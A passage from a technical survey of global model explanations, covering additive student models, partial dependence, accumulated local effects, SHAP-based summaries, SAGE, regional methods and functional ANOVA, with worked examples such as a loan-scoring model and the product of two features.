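The teachers in these experiments were neural networks, mainly with two hidden layers of 512 units each. Tan and colleagues trained two kinds of student. Student Bagged Additive Boosted Trees (SAT) fits its curves by cyclic boosting, as an EBM does. Student Additive Splines (SAS) fits cubic splines and chooses their smoothness by cross-validation. Their curves are similar, though SAT's follow sudden jumps better and can look jagged where data are sparse.

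The same method works for teachers that make decisions instead of predictions. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) applies EBMs to a wind farm control policy, and warns that an accurate and transparent model may still give explanations that an expert can't justify. Classifiers with many classes are harder to summarise this way. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that multiclass problems remain difficult even for fairly simple interpretable models.

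### Reading the curves

The horizontal axis of a shape function shows the feature's values, and the vertical axis shows what each value contributes to the student's output. The difference in height between two points is how much that output changes when the feature moves from one value to the other and the other features stay the same.

The loan model's student can be worked out by hand. Suppose employment status is unrelated to income and debts, and the part of income above 40 averages 5 over all applicants (counting zero for anyone who earns less). The student with the smallest squared error has these curves:

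- The income curve rises by one point per thousand up to 40 and by 0.8 of a point after that.
- The debts curve falls by one point per thousand.
- The employment "curve" has two values, with the self-employed 10 points below employees.

For an employee with an income of 50 and debts of 15, the student's score is 34 and the black box's is 35. For Ana, who is self-employed with the same figures, the student's score is 24 and the black box's is 15. The student would approve her loan. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that an EBM gives exact explanations of its own individual predictions. When the EBM is a student, those explanations are exact for the student but describe the black box only as well as the student matches it at that input.

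A reader still learns much more from a curve than from a single importance number. Take two features that are uniform on $(-1, 1)$, one with the curve $x$ and the other with the curve $2|x| - 1$. The heights of the two curves have the same distribution, so the average absolute height is ½ for both, and every other measure of how widely the contributions spread is also equal. Yet the output rises steadily with the first feature and falls and then rises with the second, so one can't recover the curve from an importance number. One can derive attributions from a curve, as Tan and colleagues note, both for the whole model and for one case. The attribution for one case is the curve's height at that case's value, which for a truly additive model is also the usual Shapley value.

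### A product of two features

Consider a black box that multiplies two features, $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, where both are independent and uniform on $(-1, 1)$. The student looks for curves that minimise

$$E\bigl[(x_1x_2 - h_0 - h_1(x_1) - h_2(x_2))^2\bigr]$$

Expanding the square produces cross terms such as $E[x_1x_2\,h_1(x_1)]$. Because the features are independent, this equals $E[x_1h_1(x_1)] \cdot E[x_2]$, and $E[x_2]$ is zero. The other cross terms vanish for the same reason, which leaves

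$$E[x_1^2x_2^2] + E\bigl[(h_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2))^2\bigr]$$

The student can't affect the first part, which is ⅓ × ⅓, or 1/9. The second part is smallest when the sum of the curves is zero everywhere. The best additive explanation therefore consists of two flat lines and accounts for none of the variation. Moving $x_1$ from −1 to 1 raises the output by almost 2 when $x_2$ is close to 1 and lowers it by almost 2 when $x_2$ is close to −1, but a reader who saw only the flat lines would conclude that neither feature matters. In a synthetic test by Tan and colleagues, adding the term $x_1x_2$ to a function likewise left the curves for those features unchanged.

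If the data change so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the same black box outputs $x_1^2$ on every row. A student with $h_1(x_1) = x_1^2$ and a flat second curve then has perfect fidelity, but its curves don't show the interaction. The student can be wrong when the features differ. At $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = -0.5$, the black box returns −0.25 and the student returns +0.25. Other curves would also fit the data equally well. The student could split the parabola between the two features, or add $x_1$ to one curve and subtract $x_2$ from the other.

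Real features usually fall between these extremes. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$, the best additive student reproduces a share $4\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)^2$ of the variance, which is 64% for a correlation of 0.5 and 99% for a correlation of 0.9. With any positive correlation, the student's two curves are U-shaped, although for any fixed $x_2$ the black box's output is a straight line in $x_1$. A student can therefore have high fidelity on correlated data even when its curves have the wrong shape for every individual case.

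### What no sum of curves can reach

The product is an extreme case of something that holds for every black box. Let $A$ be the additive function that comes closest to $F$ in mean squared error, and let $R = F - A$ be what remains. $R$ averages zero and is uncorrelated with every function of a single feature. If it were correlated with one, adding a small multiple of that function to $A$ would reduce the error, and $A$ would not be the closest. Now take any other additive student $G$. The difference $A - G$ is itself a sum of one-feature functions, so $R$ is uncorrelated with it, and the error splits in two:

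$$E[(F-G)^2] = E[R^2] + E[(A-G)^2]$$

The first term is the part of the black box that no sum of one-feature functions can represent, so more training cannot remove it. Tan and colleagues call it the "pure-interaction residual". The second term is the student's avoidable error, which more data and better fitting can reduce.

$R$ also averages zero at each value of each feature, which makes it hard to notice. At an income of 50, the loan model's student scores employees one point too low and self-employed applicants nine points too high. Nine applicants in ten are employees, so the errors cancel. A plot of the student's average error against either income or employment status would be flat, and the problem is visible only when the two features are considered together.

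The split between the additive part and the residual depends on the data as well as the black box. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ is entirely residual when the features are independent, but fully additive when they are equal. Fidelity therefore measures how additive the black box is on a given population, and may differ on another.

### Adding pairs of features

A function of two features reproduces the product exactly. A pair term for income and employment status also corrects the loan student. Because employment status has only two values, the term amounts to two income curves, one that rises throughout and one that starts to fall at 40. The student then gives Ana a score of 15, the same as the black box.

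Tan and colleagues give an example from Bikeshare, a data set on bicycle rentals. On working days, demand peaks at 7–9am and 5–7pm. At weekends it is very low at those hours and peaks between 10am and 4pm. A single curve for time of day has to blend the two patterns. Adding pair terms to the student cut its error in predicting actual rentals from 0.98 to 0.60, compared with 0.38 for the neural network. Some of the remaining gap may come from interactions among three or more features, since time of day and working day also interact with temperature. Pair terms can't fully represent such interactions. For example, if three independent features each average zero, the best fit to their product using curves and pair terms is zero everywhere.

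The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 66 for 12 features to 1,035 for 46, so a readable student can include only a few. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which uses an EBM to find a type of storm cloud in satellite images, describes how the program selects them. The program finishes fitting the one-feature curves, then ranks the pairs by the interactions it detects in the remaining errors, and sets the number of pairs by cross-validation. The standard ranking algorithm is FAST. This order suits the product example because the curves there are flat and the whole product remains in the errors.

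Jia and colleagues replace FAST with TabDistill, which uses a second black box to find interactions. TabDistill fits TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables, to the data. It then uses an attribution method to identify which groups of features interact in each row, and passes the most frequent groups to an EBM. The groups can contain three features. The comparison covered 79 data sets and nine selection methods, with up to eight interactions. TabDistill's average rank by absolute error on the regression tasks was 3.5, against 4.6 for FAST. All the data sets had fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features, so it is unclear whether the advantage holds for larger problems. The final EBM also learns from the true outcomes, so it is a new model rather than an explanation of TabPFN.

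Pair terms make a student harder to read, partly because their heatmaps can be complicated. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces learned by EBMs and similar models are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. His alternative restricts each pair term to a single smooth hill or hollow. On six data sets, it was about as accurate as an ordinary GAM and approached the accuracy of models with unrestricted pair terms.

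Pair terms have a less visible drawback, which is that the one-feature curves are no longer unique. The function $x_1x_2$ can appear as two flat curves and the pair term $x_1x_2$, or as two falling lines, $-x_1$ and $-x_2$, with the constant −1 and the pair term $(x_1+1)(x_2+1)$. The predictions are identical, but someone who looks only at the curves would draw different conclusions. Purification fixes this by moving everything that a one-feature curve can express out of the pair terms. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), the revised version of the distillation paper, cites a study of hospital data in which purification significantly altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Some software purifies automatically. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics*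 (2023) lists boosted trees with purified effects among its models.

### Partial dependence

One can also draw curves for a black box without training a student. The oldest common method is partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To find the height of feature $j$'s curve at the value $z$, the program sets that feature to $z$ in every data row, leaves the other features alone, and averages the black box's outputs:

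$$\hat{q}_j(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_1^i, \dots, x_{j-1}^i, z, x_{j+1}^i, \dots, x_p^i)$$

When the features are independent, this curve has the same shape as the best additive student's curve. This is because setting everybody's income to 50 gives the same average as looking only at people who earn 50, and the student's curve has to match the second average. Both methods therefore give the same income curve for the loan model as described so far.

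When features are correlated, partial dependence relies on rows that could never occur. Bikeshare records both the temperature and the "feeling temperature", which have a correlation of 0.988. To compute the curve for temperature, the program takes a freezing day, sets the temperature to that of a hot afternoon, and leaves the feeling temperature near zero. The black box was not trained on any such day, so its output there may be arbitrary.

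In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) shows how serious this problem can be. He generated 200 points close to the line $x_2 = x_1$, with the outcome $x_1 + x_2^2$, and fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. The partial dependence curve for $x_1$ was much too high at small values because the tree badly overestimated the outcome where $x_1$ is small and $x_2$ is large, a region with no data. He then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 new data sets. On many of them, the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

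A marginal plot avoids impossible rows by averaging only over rows in which the feature is already close to $z$, but it mixes the effects of correlated features. In Apley's example, $x_2$ is nearly equal to $x_1$, so the marginal plot for $x_1$ shows roughly $x_1 + x_1^2$ instead of $x_1$.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages small changes in the output instead of the output itself:

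1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain equal numbers of data rows.
2. For each row in an interval, set the feature to the interval's upper edge and then to its lower edge, keep the other features as they are, and subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains $x$.
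5. Shift the finished curve so that it averages zero.

Before the shift, the curve is

$$\hat{f}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } k} \bigl[F(z_k, x_{\setminus j}^i) - F(z_{k-1}, x_{\setminus j}^i)\bigr]$$

where $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the edges of interval $k$, $n_k$ is the number of rows in it, $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$, and $x_{\setminus j}^i$ stands for row $i$'s other features. No row moves further than the edge of its own interval, so the program rarely asks about impossible cases. In the function $x_1 + x_2^2$, the term $x_2^2$ is the same in both outputs and cancels in the subtraction, which leaves only the effect of $x_1$. Apley's ALE curves stayed close to the true effects in all 50 of the neural network runs. The user has to choose the number of intervals, and *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, uses 20 for each continuous feature.

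ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence because it needs two model outputs per row for each feature, while partial dependence needs one per row for every point on each feature's curve. With 17,000 rows and 12 numerical features, as in Bikeshare, and 50 points per curve, partial dependence takes 10.2 million outputs and ALE takes 408,000. A student needs only 17,000, one per row, but it also has to be trained.

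### Where the curves disagree

If the black box is additive, partial dependence and ALE both recover its curves, at least in principle, even when the features are correlated. Once interactions and correlations occur together, the methods give different answers. For the product $x_1x_2$ of two standard normal features, every curve is a multiple of $x^2 - 1$:

| Correlation | Additive student | ALE | Partial dependence |
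|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |

In general, the multiple is $\rho/(1+\rho^2)$ for the student and $\rho/2$ for ALE. Apley prints $\rho$ for ALE, but his own definition gives $\rho/2$. That value must be right, because with a correlation of 1 the output is $x^2$, and two curves of the printed size would add up to twice its variation. Apley argues that a U-shaped curve may be more revealing here than a flat one, but warns against interpreting one-feature curves in isolation when interactions are strong.

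In the loan model, the partial dependence and ALE curves can slope in opposite directions. Suppose one applicant in ten is still self-employed overall, but only a tenth of applicants earn more than 40, and 60% of those are self-employed. Partial dependence moves every applicant to each income in turn, so its curve still rises by 0.8 of a point per thousand above 40. At each income, ALE uses only applicants who already earn about that much. Above 40, another thousand raises the score for 40% of them and lowers it for 60%, so the ALE curve falls by 0.2 of a point per thousand.

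The additive student's income curve falls at the same rate above 40, but first jumps up by about four points at 40 (if those who earn more than 40 earn 50 on average). The black box has no such jump. The student's curve jumps because the student deducts a fixed number of points from every self-employed applicant. These applicants suddenly become common above 40, so the income curve rises there to offset part of the deduction.

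Importance scores are subject to the same disagreements. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that measures that average over all rows often give drastically different results from measures that average over similar rows when features are highly correlated, and proposes computing importance from ALE instead. In the loan example, though, ALE's falling curve still hides that employees earning over 40 gain a point for every extra thousand.

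## Global summaries built from many local explanations

BETA's rules and the curves of an additive student describe the whole black box directly. Other methods explain many individual predictions and combine the results into a global summary.

### Showing a few well-chosen cases

The simplest way to combine local explanations is to show people a small selection of them. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed this in the paper that introduced LIME. They assume that a reader has time for a fixed number of explanations, and their method, SP-LIME, searches for the set that covers the most important features.

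LIME first explains every case. Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of case $i$. For text, the overall importance of a feature is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, and a set of cases $V$ scores

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\,]\; I_j$$

The program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the case that raises the score most. The resulting set always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible score. This guarantee is more useful than BETA's because the score contains no large constants and is zero for an empty set.

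Ribeiro and colleagues tested the selection on pairs of random forests that were equally accurate on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. The forests could use artificial features that only seemed informative. A simulated user distrusted any prediction that depended on these features. It picked the better forest more often with cases from SP-LIME than with random cases, especially when it saw few explanations.

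The score only records whether a feature appears in an explanation, so it can miss differences in the direction of the feature's effect. Suppose LIME lists two features for each loan applicant. A typical employee's explanation gives income a slope of +1 and debts a slope of −1, while Ana's gives both a slope of −1. Once the program has picked the employee, Ana's explanation adds nothing to the score, because it contains the same two features. The risk officer may never see a case in which a higher income lowers the model's output.

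One can also average LIME's weights over all cases. Zokaitytė's master's thesis, *Agreguoto LIME pritaikymo globaliam klasifikavimo modelių paaiškinamumui tyrimas* (2025), found that the combined scores became more stable when explanations with well-fitting linear models counted for more.

### Bars, dots and curves from SHAP values

With SHAP, the most common global summary is the mean absolute value of each feature's attributions over a data set. People usually draw it as a bar chart and often discard the features with the shortest bars.

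This requires SHAP values for every row, which can take a long time. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) presented TreeExplainer, which computes exact Shapley values for tree-based models in polynomial time. They estimated that a method that works for any model would have needed almost two days of processor time for one of their data sets, of 10,745 visits by kidney patients.

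They also proposed plots that keep the individual values. A summary plot has a row for each feature, with a dot in each row for each person. In their model of mortality among 14,407 Americans, many medical tests had long tails of dots on the high-risk side. Such a test can have a short bar because abnormal results are rare, even though they matter a great deal to the few people who have them.

A SHAP scatter plot shows one feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. If the black box is additive and the program averages absent features over the whole data set, everyone with the same feature value gets the same attribution. Vertical spread at a given feature value is therefore a sign of interaction. In the mortality model, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older people.

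Averaging the attributions at each feature value turns the scatter plot into a curve that looks like the shape function of an additive model.

### The product of two features again

The black box $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, with independent features that are uniform on $(-1, 1)$, shows how much these summaries can differ. If only one feature is known, the expected output is zero, because the other feature averages zero. The first feature to enter therefore contributes nothing, and the second contributes the whole product. Averaged over the two possible orders, each feature receives

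$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \frac{x_1x_2}{2}$$

At $(0.5, 0.8)$ the output is 0.4 and each feature receives an attribution of 0.2, while at $(0.5, -0.8)$ each receives −0.2. For any value of $x_1$, the attributions at positive values of $x_2$ cancel those at negative values, so the averaged curve is zero everywhere. The mean absolute value ignores the signs and is ½ × ½ × ½, or 0.125, for each feature.

The curve therefore suggests that neither feature matters, while the bar chart suggests that both do, although both summaries use the same local values. The curve shows whether a given value of $x_1$ raises or lowers the output on average, and the bar shows how far the attributions for $x_1$ typically are from zero, in either direction. The bar chart can't show that the features interact, because the additive function $(x_1 + x_2)/4$ also gives 0.125 for each feature. A scatter plot can distinguish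 the two functions, because the dots lie on a straight line for the additive function and fill a bow-tie shape between the lines $x_1/2$ and $-x_1/2$ for the product.

The averaged curve is flat for the same reason the additive student's curves are. When features are independent, the Shapley rule divides each interaction equally among the features involved. An interaction averages to zero at each value of each feature, so averaging the attributions removes it. This leaves the curve that the best additive student would learn, shifted so that its average is zero.

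The equal division also affects scatter plots. Suppose income and employment status are unrelated in the loan data, and the program computes SHAP values by averaging over all applicants. Above an income of 40, the true slopes are +1 point per thousand for employees and −1 for the self-employed, but the income plot shows two lines with slopes of +0.9 and −0.1. The average slope is +0.8, so the self-employed differ from it by −1.8, and SHAP assigns half of that difference to employment status instead of income. The plot still shows that the two groups differ, but Ana's steep fall looks almost flat.

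### A feature with no SHAP value may still matter

A mean absolute value of zero requires every attribution to be zero, so it might seem safe to discard such a feature. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that it isn't. Their counterexample uses data that lie on a ring, but a table with six cells is enough. Suppose $x_1$ can be P, Q or R and $x_2$ can be 0 or 1, and the black box gives these outputs:

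| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ = P (25% of cases) | −1 | 3 (never occurs) |
| $x_1$ = Q (25%) | 1 | −3 (never occurs) |
| $x_1$ = R (50%) | 0 (never occurs) | 0 |

Among real cases with $x_2 = 0$, the output depends entirely on $x_1$. In a case with P, if $x_1$ enters first, $x_2$ is still unknown, so the expected output rises from 0 to 1, the average of −1 and 3. If $x_1$ enters second, the expected output falls from 0 to −1, so the two contributions cancel. The same happens with Q, and with R both contributions are zero, so $x_1$ gets zero attribution in every real case. For P and Q, the entire attribution goes to $x_2$, although it has the same value in both.

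The outputs for impossible cases hide the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the average also covers the impossible combinations. In the table, this raises the mean absolute value of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5. They prove that a feature whose SHAP values are zero on all such combinations has no effect on the output, and that a small average limits the effect of removing the feature. They also prove a similar result for Kernel SHAP, which holds even when Kernel SHAP approximates the true values poorly.

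The test can miss columns that could be discarded. If two columns are identical and the model uses only the first, the first column's SHAP values would not be zero, even though one could discard it and read its value from the second.

### SAGE: dividing the model's performance

Mean absolute SHAP values measure how much a feature moves the predictions, whether or not the predictions improve. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, instead apply the Shapley rule to the model's performance. Their method is SAGE (Shapley Additive Global Importance). It defines the value of a group of features $S$ as the reduction in average loss that those features bring:

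$$v(S) = E\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - E\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ is the loss (such as squared error), $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction, and $f_S$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known.

Suppose the true outcome in the product example is exactly $x_1x_2$, and the loss is squared error. With no features or only one, the prediction is zero and the average loss is 1/9. With both, the loss is zero, so each feature is credited with half the reduction, or 1/18. If the true outcomes were instead random noise around zero that was unrelated to either feature, the model's predictions would add 1/9 to the loss and each feature would receive −1/18. The mean absolute SHAP value would be 0.125 in both situations, because it doesn't depend on the outcomes.

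SAGE values are also the average of SHAP values computed for the loss on each case. Lundberg and colleagues had already used these per-case values to monitor models. They swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through a set of hospital records. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the loss attributed to one of the rooms changed clearly when it began. SAGE avoids explaining each case separately, which reduced the number of model evaluations by a factor of 100 to 10,000 in tests by Covert and colleagues. In practice, it fills in absent features with values drawn from the whole data set, so it can create impossible cases, as partial dependence does.

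To test the scores, Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of features and compared each model's performance with the total score of its features. On five data sets, the correlations for SAGE ranged from 0.49 on images of digits to 0.99 on bank marketing data. A much simpler method, which shuffles one column at a time and measures the loss of accuracy, had correlations within about 0.003 of SAGE's on every data set. Scoring each feature by retraining without it worked badly on the images, with a correlation of −0.45, because removing a single pixel makes hardly any difference.

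### Where each local explanation applies

Lakkaraju and Caruana designed BETA to explain a model in "unambiguous, well-defined regions" of its inputs. A collection of LIME models doesn't meet that standard, because it doesn't specify which model applies where. Suppose the risk officer has Ana's explanation and wants to know about another self-employed applicant with the same debts but an income of 35. The two applicants look similar, but a higher income raises the second applicant's score until income reaches 40, and Ana's explanation doesn't show that boundary.

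*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) addresses part of this problem with MAPLE, a method that uses a random forest to choose the neighbours for each local linear model. MAPLE can detect global patterns that reveal the limits of its local explanations, but it doesn't sort cases into groups that share an explanation.

Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020), build a tree of such groups. Each case $i$ starts with its own linear explanation $\theta_i$, and the method minimises

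$$\sum_i \Bigl[\sum_{z \in N_i} \psi(x_i, z)\bigl(f(z) - g(z)^\top\theta_i\bigr)^2 + \alpha_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert_1\Bigr] + \beta\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\lVert\theta_i - \theta_j\rVert_2$$

The first term is LIME's error against the black box $f$ on perturbed copies $z$, weighted by $\psi$, with $g$ supplying the features. The second keeps the explanations short. The third penalises differences between the explanations of different cases. With $\beta = 0$, every case keeps its own LIME explanation, and these explanations are the leaves of the tree. As $\beta$ increases, similar explanations merge, until a single explanation at the root covers the whole data set. A user can raise $w_{ij}$ for two cases that ought to have similar explanations.

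In data on pump failures in 2,500 wells, the method found two groups among pumps of the same type. Experts recognised the groups as pumps from different manufacturers, which behave differently. For the product example, the root would have slopes of about zero, but four groups, one for each combination of signs, would have slopes of about ½ or −½. A new case takes the explanation of its nearest training case, so exactly one explanation applies to it at each level. Unlike BETA's groups, these have no readable conditions, so a reader has to work out what their members have in common.

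### R-LOCO and features that matter only elsewhere

R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates) forms groups in a different way. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS as a response to a flaw they see in LIME and local Shapley values. One of their examples is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0\\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0\end{cases}$$

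with six independent features, all uniform on $(-1, 1)$. When $x_6$ is negative, a change in $x_3$ alone has no effect on the output, yet $x_3$ usually has a Shapley value other than zero. In half of the orders it enters before $x_6$, when either formula could still apply, and contributes $x_3/2$. In the other half it contributes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore $x_3/4$, while that of $x_1$ is $3x_1/4$. If $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_3 = 0.9$, the feature that has no local effect receives three times as much credit.

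Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. Shapley values compare a case with the whole population, in which $x_6$ is often positive and $x_3$ does matter. Amoukou and Brunel also state that Shapley values can credit "globally irrelevant" features, but they apply this term to any feature that doesn't mark the boundary of a region, including $x_3$, which the model uses in half of all cases. When features are independent, a feature the model never uses always has a Shapley value of zero.

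R-LOCO works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the features, then another model without each feature in turn.
2. For each case, record how much the error increases when each feature is missing.
3. Cluster the cases by these increases instead of by their inputs.
4. Average the increases within each cluster, and use the averages as the explanation for every case in it.

A new case joins the nearest cluster. The method needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so it also works when nobody can query the black box.

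Amoukou and Brunel tested it on three functions that switch between formulas. For each method, they counted how many of the active formula's features it ranked at the top, leaving out the features that control the switch.

| Method | Linear pieces | Pieces with squares and roots | Pieces with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
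| One global ranking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Local Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The gap between the first two rows shows how much R-LOCO depends on finding the right clusters. The 41% for Shapley values is hard to reconcile with their definition. For the piecewise linear function above, exact Shapley values multiply the active features by ¾ and the inactive ones by ¼. By direct calculation, the active features would then fill about 80% of the top two places. The low figure may come from the way the experiment computed or ranked the values, so it is weak evidence against Shapley values.

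On two real data sets, Amoukou and Brunel replaced the highest-ranked features with zeros and measured how much the predictions worsened. On the diabetes data, predictions worsened most when the features were chosen by R-LOCO. The same was true of the top three features on the California housing data, but beyond those, another regional method did slightly better.

R-LOCO measures the size of a feature's effect but not its direction. In the product example, leaving out either feature reduces the prediction to zero, so the squared error increases by $(x_1x_2)^2$ for both. The clusters therefore group cases by the size of the output and can't show when $x_1$ raises or lowers it. Amoukou and Brunel discuss a similar failure for $x_2 \cdot \text{sgn}(x_1)$, which changes sign with $x_1$, and suggest also recording the signed change in the prediction. This doesn't work if $x_2$ can have either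 sign. A case with $x_1$ negative and $x_2 = 0.5$ has the same record as one with $x_1$ positive and $x_2 = -0.5$, although raising $x_2$ lowers the output in the first case and raises it in the second.

### A separate linear model for every case

Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, give each case its own linear student, and let that student make the prediction. The method is therefore a transparent replacement for the black box and not a post-hoc explanation of it. The student for a case $x^*$ learns from true outcomes, and gives training case $x_j$ a weight proportional to

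$$\exp\left(-\frac{(T(x_j) - T(x^*))^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $T$ is the teacher's prediction and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those predictions over the training cases. Neighbours are thus cases with similar predictions, even if their features differ. The teacher's prediction for $x^*$ also enters the fit as an extra data point. If the teacher doesn't beat an ordinary linear model in cross-validation, the method uses that linear model for every case.

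Craig and colleagues illustrate this with Auto MPG, a data set on cars' fuel economy, using 235 cars for training. On the remaining cars, the mean squared error was 10.81 for a single lasso, 5.25 for the teacher, TabPFN, and 5.59 for the local students. The students' coefficients varied between cars. The number of cylinders helped to predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient, while the single lasso gave it a coefficient of zero. Craig and colleagues also refit the students many times with a little random noise and cluster the coefficients to find groups of cases with similar models. They report that the students came close to their teachers' accuracy across 17 data sets.

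Cases can have similar predictions for different reasons. Ana and an employee with an income of 30 and debts of 15 both have a score of 15, so they would count as close neighbours. Most applicants are employees, so Ana's student model would probably have a positive income slope, even if it predicted her score accurately.

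## What can be proved about global and local explanations

Ana and the risk officer get different answers from the loan model, and both answers are right. Researchers have proved when local and global explanations must agree. They have also identified questions that no one can answer from some explanations, however carefully the explanations are computed.

### How Shapley values share out interactions

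One can write any black box as a constant plus functions of one feature, functions of two features, and so on:

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{1 \dots d}(x)$$

The functions of one feature are main effects, and the others are interactions. As with the pair terms of a GAM, the split isn't unique without an extra rule. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, base theirs on averages. Let $v(S)$ be the black box's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the other features take values from the whole data set. Exactly one decomposition satisfies the rule, and its terms are

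$$f_\varnothing = v(\varnothing), \qquad f_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing), \qquad f_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

with the same alternating pattern for larger groups. A main effect is therefore the partial dependence curve minus the average output.

Shapley values that use this $v$ are called interventional, and Kernel SHAP approximates them. Observational Shapley values instead average only over rows that share the known feature values.

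Adding up the terms for every group inside $S$ gives back $v(S)$. When feature $i$ joins $S$, the value changes by exactly those terms that involve $i$ and whose other features are already present. Each order of entry therefore credits an interaction in full to whichever of its features enters last. Over all orders, each of the $k$ features in an interaction is last equally often, so each receives $1/k$ of it:

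$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that the equal split also holds for observational Shapley values, though the terms are different.

Hiabu and colleagues show how the split can mislead, using the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$. Both features have mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.3. For a person with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the main effect of $x_1$ is 0.4 and the interaction is −0.8. The Shapley value of $x_1$ adds half the interaction to the main effect, which gives zero. Yet raising $x_1$ by 0.1 would lower the function's output for this person by 0.04. A reader who saw the 0.4 and the −0.8 separately would know the feature matters.

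In an additive black box, every interaction is zero and the formula reduces to $\phi_i = f_i(x_i)$, the height of the feature's curve. The local explanation of any case therefore consists of points on the global one. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this for interventional Shapley values, even when the features are correlated. To check this, they trained an additive model on commuting data and ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings. The values for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

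Observational Shapley values agree with the curves only if the features are independent. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$, and the two are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8. If only $x_2$ is known, the expected output is $0.8x_2$. Since $x_2$ enters first in half of the orders, its Shapley value is $0.4x_2$, even though the model does not use it.

How far this agreement extends to real black boxes depends on how additive they are. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average number of features per term, giving larger terms more weight, for several kinds of model on four data sets, and the results varied widely. The average was very high for k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training cases, but that model tended to be less accurate than the additive one.

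One remedy is to attribute the output to groups of features as well as to single ones. Bordt and von Luxburg define such attributions for groups of up to $n$ features, and prove that these attributions recover any model whose interactions involve at most $n$ features. But interactions among many features are hard to estimate. In a test with ten features and up to a million samples, an interaction among three features could be measured precisely, while one among seven could only be detected.

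An explanation that listed every term for a case would no longer be purely local, because any other case with the same values for some group of features would share that group's terms. Hiabu and colleagues conclude that a local explanation that accounts for all interactions is a global one. With ten features, there are 1,023 terms besides the constant, which is too many to read and, for most models, takes a lot of computation. Boosted trees are an exception because each tree uses only a few features. If one tree uses features 1 and 2 and another uses 3, 4 and 5, the program needs 10 averages instead of 31.

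The decomposition also depends on the choice of rule. Generalised functional ANOVA, an older alternative, requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group of its own features. For the product of two correlated features, this rule gives the same U-shaped main effects as the additive student, while the interventional main effects are flat. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) gives an explicit formula for features with a fixed set of categories, and uses it to build Shapley values that match the interventional ones when the features are independent. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) derives a unique and stable representation of the terms and uses it in a simple explainer for any model. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*,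 classify many local and global methods by how the distribution of the features enters and how much of the interactions each feature receives. Because methods differ in these choices, two of them can disagree about the same prediction without either being wrong.

### Perfect fidelity and the wrong feature

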